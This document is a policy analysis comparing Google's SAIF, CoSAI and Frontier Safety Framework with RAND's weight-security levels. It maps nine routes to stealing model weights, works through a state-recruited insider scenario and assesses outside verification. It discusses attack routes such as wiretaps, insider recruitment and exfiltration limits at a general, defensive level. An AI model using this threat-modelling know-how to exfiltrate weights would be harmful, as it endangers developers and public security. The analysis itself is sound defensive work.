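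Google DeepMind also writes that it may wait until a model reaches a capability level to choose specific mitigations, based on the threats at that time. This makes sense for measures that a company can introduce quickly, since attack methods change. It works badly for SL4, because RAND expects a developer to build critical protections into hardware, which may require changes to how its data centres are set up. RAND also calls for a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have worked hands-on against capable state attackers or carried out similar operations themselves.

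RAND advises a company that has to move up several levels within a few years to start on the slow measures of the higher levels while still finishing the lower ones. Google may well be doing this, but the FSF does not set a date or capability at which work on Level 4 has to begin.

### Nine routes to the weights

The table shows how far the three sets of guidance address RAND's nine categories of attack. "Covered" means at least one measure or risk entry clearly concerns the category. "Partly" means only a general measure, a warning or a single example applies. In the FSF column, "Partly" is also used when the measure first appears at Level 3 or 4, because Google recommends those levels only for models that speed up or automate AI research. The ratings for CoSAI take into account the contents of the Risk Map that Google donated.

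| Category of attack | SAIF | CoSAI | FSF 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Covered: "Secure-by-Default ML Tooling" | Covered: the same control, from the donated map | Covered: "proactive threat hunting" at Level 2+ |
| Compromising existing credentials | Covered: "Model and Data Access Controls" | Covered: minimal, monitored and temporary permissions | Covered: "identity and access management practices" |
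| Undermining the access control system | Partly: general advice on secure tools | Partly: logs that reveal tampering | Partly: "harden infrastructure" at Level 3 |
| Bypassing the main security system, for example through a forgotten copy | Covered: "Model and Data Inventory Management" | Covered: the same control, and a warning about misconfigured cloud infrastructure | Partly: "minimizing potential attack surface" at Level 4 |
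| AI-specific attacks | Covered: entries on prompt injection and reverse engineering | Covered: model extraction, matched to ATLAS | Covered: "sandboxed environments" for untrusted inputs at Level 2+ |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps | Partly: encryption to keep models from "being stolen" | Partly: a warning about weak network controls | Partly: "isolate model weights" at Level 4 |
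| Physical access, including attacks on hardware | Partly: an example of theft from a device | Partly: the same example, from the donated map | Partly: "enhanced data center security" at Level 4 |
| Supply chain | Covered: tracking of "supply chain assets, code and training data" | Covered: a whole workstream, with records of origin and model signing | Absent: a check of training data for tampering, but nothing on suppliers or equipment |
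| Human intelligence, such as bribery or recruitment | Partly: an insider as a possible thief, and limits on access | Partly: early signing, which can expose an employee's changes to a model | Covered: "dedicated insider risk teams" and background checks at Level 2+ |

SAIF and CoSAI cover five categories and partly cover the other four. The FSF covers four, partly covers four and omits one. The marks show whether a measure exists, not how strong it is, so Google's general guide can cover more categories than its policy for dangerous models without offering stronger protection. SAIF covers many topics in little detail. The FSF gives short lists of examples and relies on RAND's goals for the rest.

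The gaps matter because, as RAND points out, strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. Even if a company fixes every flaw in its software, a foreign intelligence service can still bribe an employee.

No document fully covers attacks on the access control system, on isolated or wiretapped networks, or on buildings and hardware. States have some of their biggest advantages in these areas. RAND rates a wiretap as unlikely to work for an amateur but very likely to work for a top-priority state operation. It rates armed break-ins as improbable for everyone except states, and difficult for less capable state operations.

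For two of these categories, the FSF gives specific measures only at Level 4. A developer at Level 2+ might have excellent insider risk staff and still find no guidance in the FSF on securing a data centre against intruders. The Ding case showed that Google does have physical security, but it is hard to tell from the framework how much of it would protect a dangerous model.

### What an outsider can verify

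A company's answers to the SAIF questionnaire stay private, so no one else can use them as evidence. Anyone can check CoSAI's model signatures, but the signatures can't show whether someone has copied a model.

At least once a year, Google DeepMind assesses whether it has followed the FSF and whether the framework is still appropriate, and corporate governance bodies review the result. Google does not commit to publishing the assessment. Even a short public summary could show whether any model had needed Level 2+ and whether Google had used an exception.

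Governments might learn more, but only if Google concludes that a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk. In that case, Google aims to share information with them that may include its mitigation plans and how it expects those plans to reduce the risk. That could give officials a proper explanation of weight security.

RAND expects outside testing much earlier. Its SL2 benchmark requires an accredited third party to review the system and try to break in. At SL3, an elite outside team also gets the system's design and code, plus employee credentials to test what an insider could do. Google says in the FSF that its infrastructure undergoes penetration tests, but doesn't say who conducts them or what access the testers get.

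Anthropic's version 2.2 was firmer on this point. According to METR, Anthropic expected its audits to include independent validation of its threat assessment, checks on a sample of its controls and tests by well-known expert red-teamers. Someone outside the security team would therefore have examined the evidence, although the findings went to Anthropic's management and the public would not necessarily have seen them either.

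Staging a realistic state attack to test Level 4 security would be expensive. RAND suggests a more modest check for SL4, in which software inside the protected area continually tries to contact the outside world and a team of people looks for paths the software missed. If Google ran such tests, it could publish the number of failures without revealing how its defences work.

### When a foreign service recruits an employee

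Suppose a researcher working on a frontier model has authorised access to its weights. A foreign intelligence service cultivates her over several months, then asks her to help it obtain the weights.

An employee approached by a foreign government's recruiter may not know whom she is dealing with. RAND explains that recruiters can pose as someone else and invent a purpose that fits the employee's beliefs. For example, a recruiter might pose as a transparency campaigner to someone who thinks AI companies are too secretive. Loyal employees are therefore at risk too, and a company can't rely on its staff refusing to work for a foreign government.

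| Framework or level | What Google asks for or suggests | What it means for the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| SAIF | Minimal access, an inventory of models, monitoring, and security awareness training | She may lose access she doesn't need, but she keeps what her job requires |
| FSF Level 2+ | Insider risk teams, background and identity checks, and threat hunting with incident response at any hour | Staff may notice a change in her behaviour or unusual activity on her account |
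| FSF Level 3 | The measures of Level 2+, plus measures against access by one person alone and against exfiltration | She needs a colleague's approval, and technical barriers make copying harder |
| FSF Level 4 | The measures of Levels 2+ and 3, plus isolated weights, stronger data centre security and fewer points of attack | Even with an accomplice, she would face further barriers |

Google presents the measures for all three FSF levels as things a level "may include", so none of them is strictly compulsory.

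The biggest change in this example comes at Level 3, where the company no longer has to trust the researcher's judgement alone. Under SAIF and Level 2+, the company depends mainly on noticing that something is wrong. Background checks help little if the service approaches her years after she was hired, and an insider risk team has to recognise the warning signs in time.

RAND's SL3 benchmark includes strict safeguards against insider theft. The company screens employees with access to the weights every six months and trains all staff to recognise suspicious approaches from outsiders. Training is useful only if staff who notice worrying behaviour in a colleague also know whom to tell. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40 percent of convicted employee theft cases, other people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest.

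The benchmark also lets no more than 20 people copy the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each authorised copy. One of RAND's options lets researchers run their own code next to the weights but limits how much data they can take out, for example to one gigabyte a month. At that rate, a single researcher would need about 83 years to move a one-terabyte model. RAND recommends a wide safety margin because part of a model, or a compressed version, could still be dangerous.

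At SL4, the limit is built into the hardware and applies to all connections combined. With RAND's example cap of 5 percent of the model's size per year, a full copy would take 20 years. No single person or pair can enter the protected area without further approval. RAND also recommends vetting people with direct access to the weights as strictly as the US government vets staff who handle nuclear weapons, with help from counterintelligence agencies if possible. It also recommends occasional integrity tests, though it acknowledges that it is unclear how well they predict misconduct.

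The researcher spans more than one of RAND's attacker classes. She has the access of an insider, who belongs in OC3, but the service behind her has the money, patience and technical help of OC4 or OC5. It could recruit a second employee to approve her requests, or advise her on how to avoid suspicion. Google's claim that Level 2+ addresses insider threats therefore may not cover an insider working for a state. Of the levels Google recommends, only Level 4 has a goal that clearly covers one.

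The measures at lower levels would still hinder an employee stealing weights for a foreign government. A rule that two people must approve access works the same way whether she is acting for a state or out of greed. The state can get around the rule, but it needs more people and runs a greater risk of discovery.

### SAIF as guidance for companies that use AI

One defence of SAIF, supported by Google's own descriptions, is that it was never a standard for protecting frontier weights. A paper from Google (2025) describes the framework as designed for practitioners (security professionals, developers and data scientists). Google consultants Curry and Chuvakin (2025) call the 2023 version a "technology-agnostic, conceptual guide" in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*. Customers later asked for more detail, so the two announced a technical paper that turns each control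 into steps for Google's cloud service.

CoSAI has a similar audience. Its review of its second year describes its mission as creating and sharing best practices for "secure AI deployment". Its risk governance workstream develops checklists to help practitioners manage and monitor their AI products. Even its concern about employees differs from RAND's, because it is more about everyday work than espionage. CoSAI's *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI* points out that everyone in a company now uses AI while also having access to company systems.

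The strongest version of this defence is about cost. An online shop that rents a model has no frontier weights to lose. If Google told it to isolate its servers and screen staff like nuclear weapons personnel, the shop would waste money or ignore the whole guide. RAND advises organisations at the lowest security levels to rely on established products instead of building their own, because these organisations are more likely to introduce new flaws than fix old ones.

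The table of attack categories largely supports the view that SAIF is good advice for ordinary companies. SAIF is strongest on credentials, inventories, AI-specific attacks and supply chains, which matter to these companies. Its weakest areas include wiretaps and physical attacks on hardware, which few of them need to worry about.

The defence doesn't cover everything Google says about SAIF, though. Google addresses part of the Risk Map to companies that create models, and its *Why SAIF?* page lists model exfiltration first among the risks SAIF is designed to help mitigate. Developers and data scientists at a frontier company are practitioners too. Google can reasonably ask readers not to judge SAIF as a weight security standard, but then they have no reason to treat it as evidence that Gemini's weights are safe from theft by a state.

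### SAIF as the way Google carries out the FSF

The opposite argument is that SAIF does address state theft, because Google DeepMind uses it, along with the company's common security infrastructure, to implement the FSF's security levels. On this view, the FSF sets the security goals, SAIF organises the work of meeting them, and the company's existing defences provide most of the protection.

Google has long been building those defences, and its summary of SAIF tells organisations to use infrastructure protections and expertise "built over the last two decades". When SAIF appeared, Google's security staff had been dealing with threats from states for more than thirteen years. In January 2010, Google announced that an attack on its systems, later called Operation Aurora, had come from China.

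RAND also uses Google's technology and staff as examples of good practice. Its SL2 benchmark mentions Google's Keystore as a system for protecting encryption keys. At SL3, it gives experience on Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown software flaws, as an example of the background an elite outside tester might have. At SL4, it suggests devices as restricted as a Chromebook. A small AI company would have to buy or build much of what Google already has.

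Together, SAIF and the FSF cover six of the nine categories in the table. SAIF adds supply chain tracking, which the FSF lacks, and an inventory to find forgotten copies of the weights. The FSF adds insider risk teams and background checks.

The other three are the access control system, networks and physical access. SAIF offers only general help with these, and the FSF adds little below Levels 3 and 4. Using one document to implement the other therefore doesn't solve the problem. If a model needs only Level 2+, SAIF gives Google no reason to protect it against a state's intelligence service.

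Google's experience with foreign hackers is better evidence of its skill than of its ability to prevent theft. Aurora compromised trade secrets, and RAND lists Google among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Google has probably learned a great deal from Aurora, which happened long ago, but the Ding case is more recent. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage as well as theft, though the judge later threw out the espionage convictions. His uploads went unnoticed for a long time, so Google's experience with foreign hackers is not enough to show that it would catch a well-trained insider recruited by a state.

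People outside Google also can't easily test this argument. Google may already protect Gemini's weights far better than Level 2+ requires, but it doesn't claim in the FSF that SAIF and its common infrastructure would stop a state. Supporters of the argument have to infer that they would from the company's reputation.

### State-level protection as a distant promise

A more critical reading is that neither SAIF nor the FSF covers theft by states in practice, because version 3.1 of the FSF recommends state-level protection (Level 4) only once a model has fully automated AI research.

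By Google's account, Gemini 4 Argon has not significantly accelerated AI research from start to finish, so the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) doesn't currently call for protecting its weights against theft by states. But states are likely to want a model long before it reaches that point. Google accepts this for models that could help with cyberattacks, and a model that helps find flaws in hospital software would interest an intelligence agency even if it couldn't replace a research team.

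The FSF does partly address theft by states, since the goal of Level 4 concerns them. Some measures at Level 2+ would also make a state's work harder. Red teams that imitate advanced persistent threat groups may find weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service would otherwise use. A cheap, low-priority attempt by a state might fail at Level 3 or even lower.

But the critical reading is right about the timing. As the table shows, the FSF specifies measures for physical security and isolated weights only at Level 4. Unless Google exceeds its own minimum, a model that a state targets before full automation could have weaker protection in those areas.

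The Level 4 threshold also creates a problem just below it. A model that could automate nearly all, but not all, of Google's teams working on AI capabilities would reach the Level 3 threshold but not the Level 4 one. A state with many chips and good engineers could steal that model, have its own researchers do the remaining work, and perhaps automate that work later. The state would gain much of what Level 4 is supposed to deny it, even though Google was following its own recommendation.

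Google could fix this without applying Level 4 to every dangerous model. It could recommend Level 4 for models approaching full automation and treat a state's likely interest as a reason for stronger protection in other capability areas, such as cyberattacks. This would slow research and make it more expensive sooner, but the protection would be in place before a state had its strongest reason to steal the weights.
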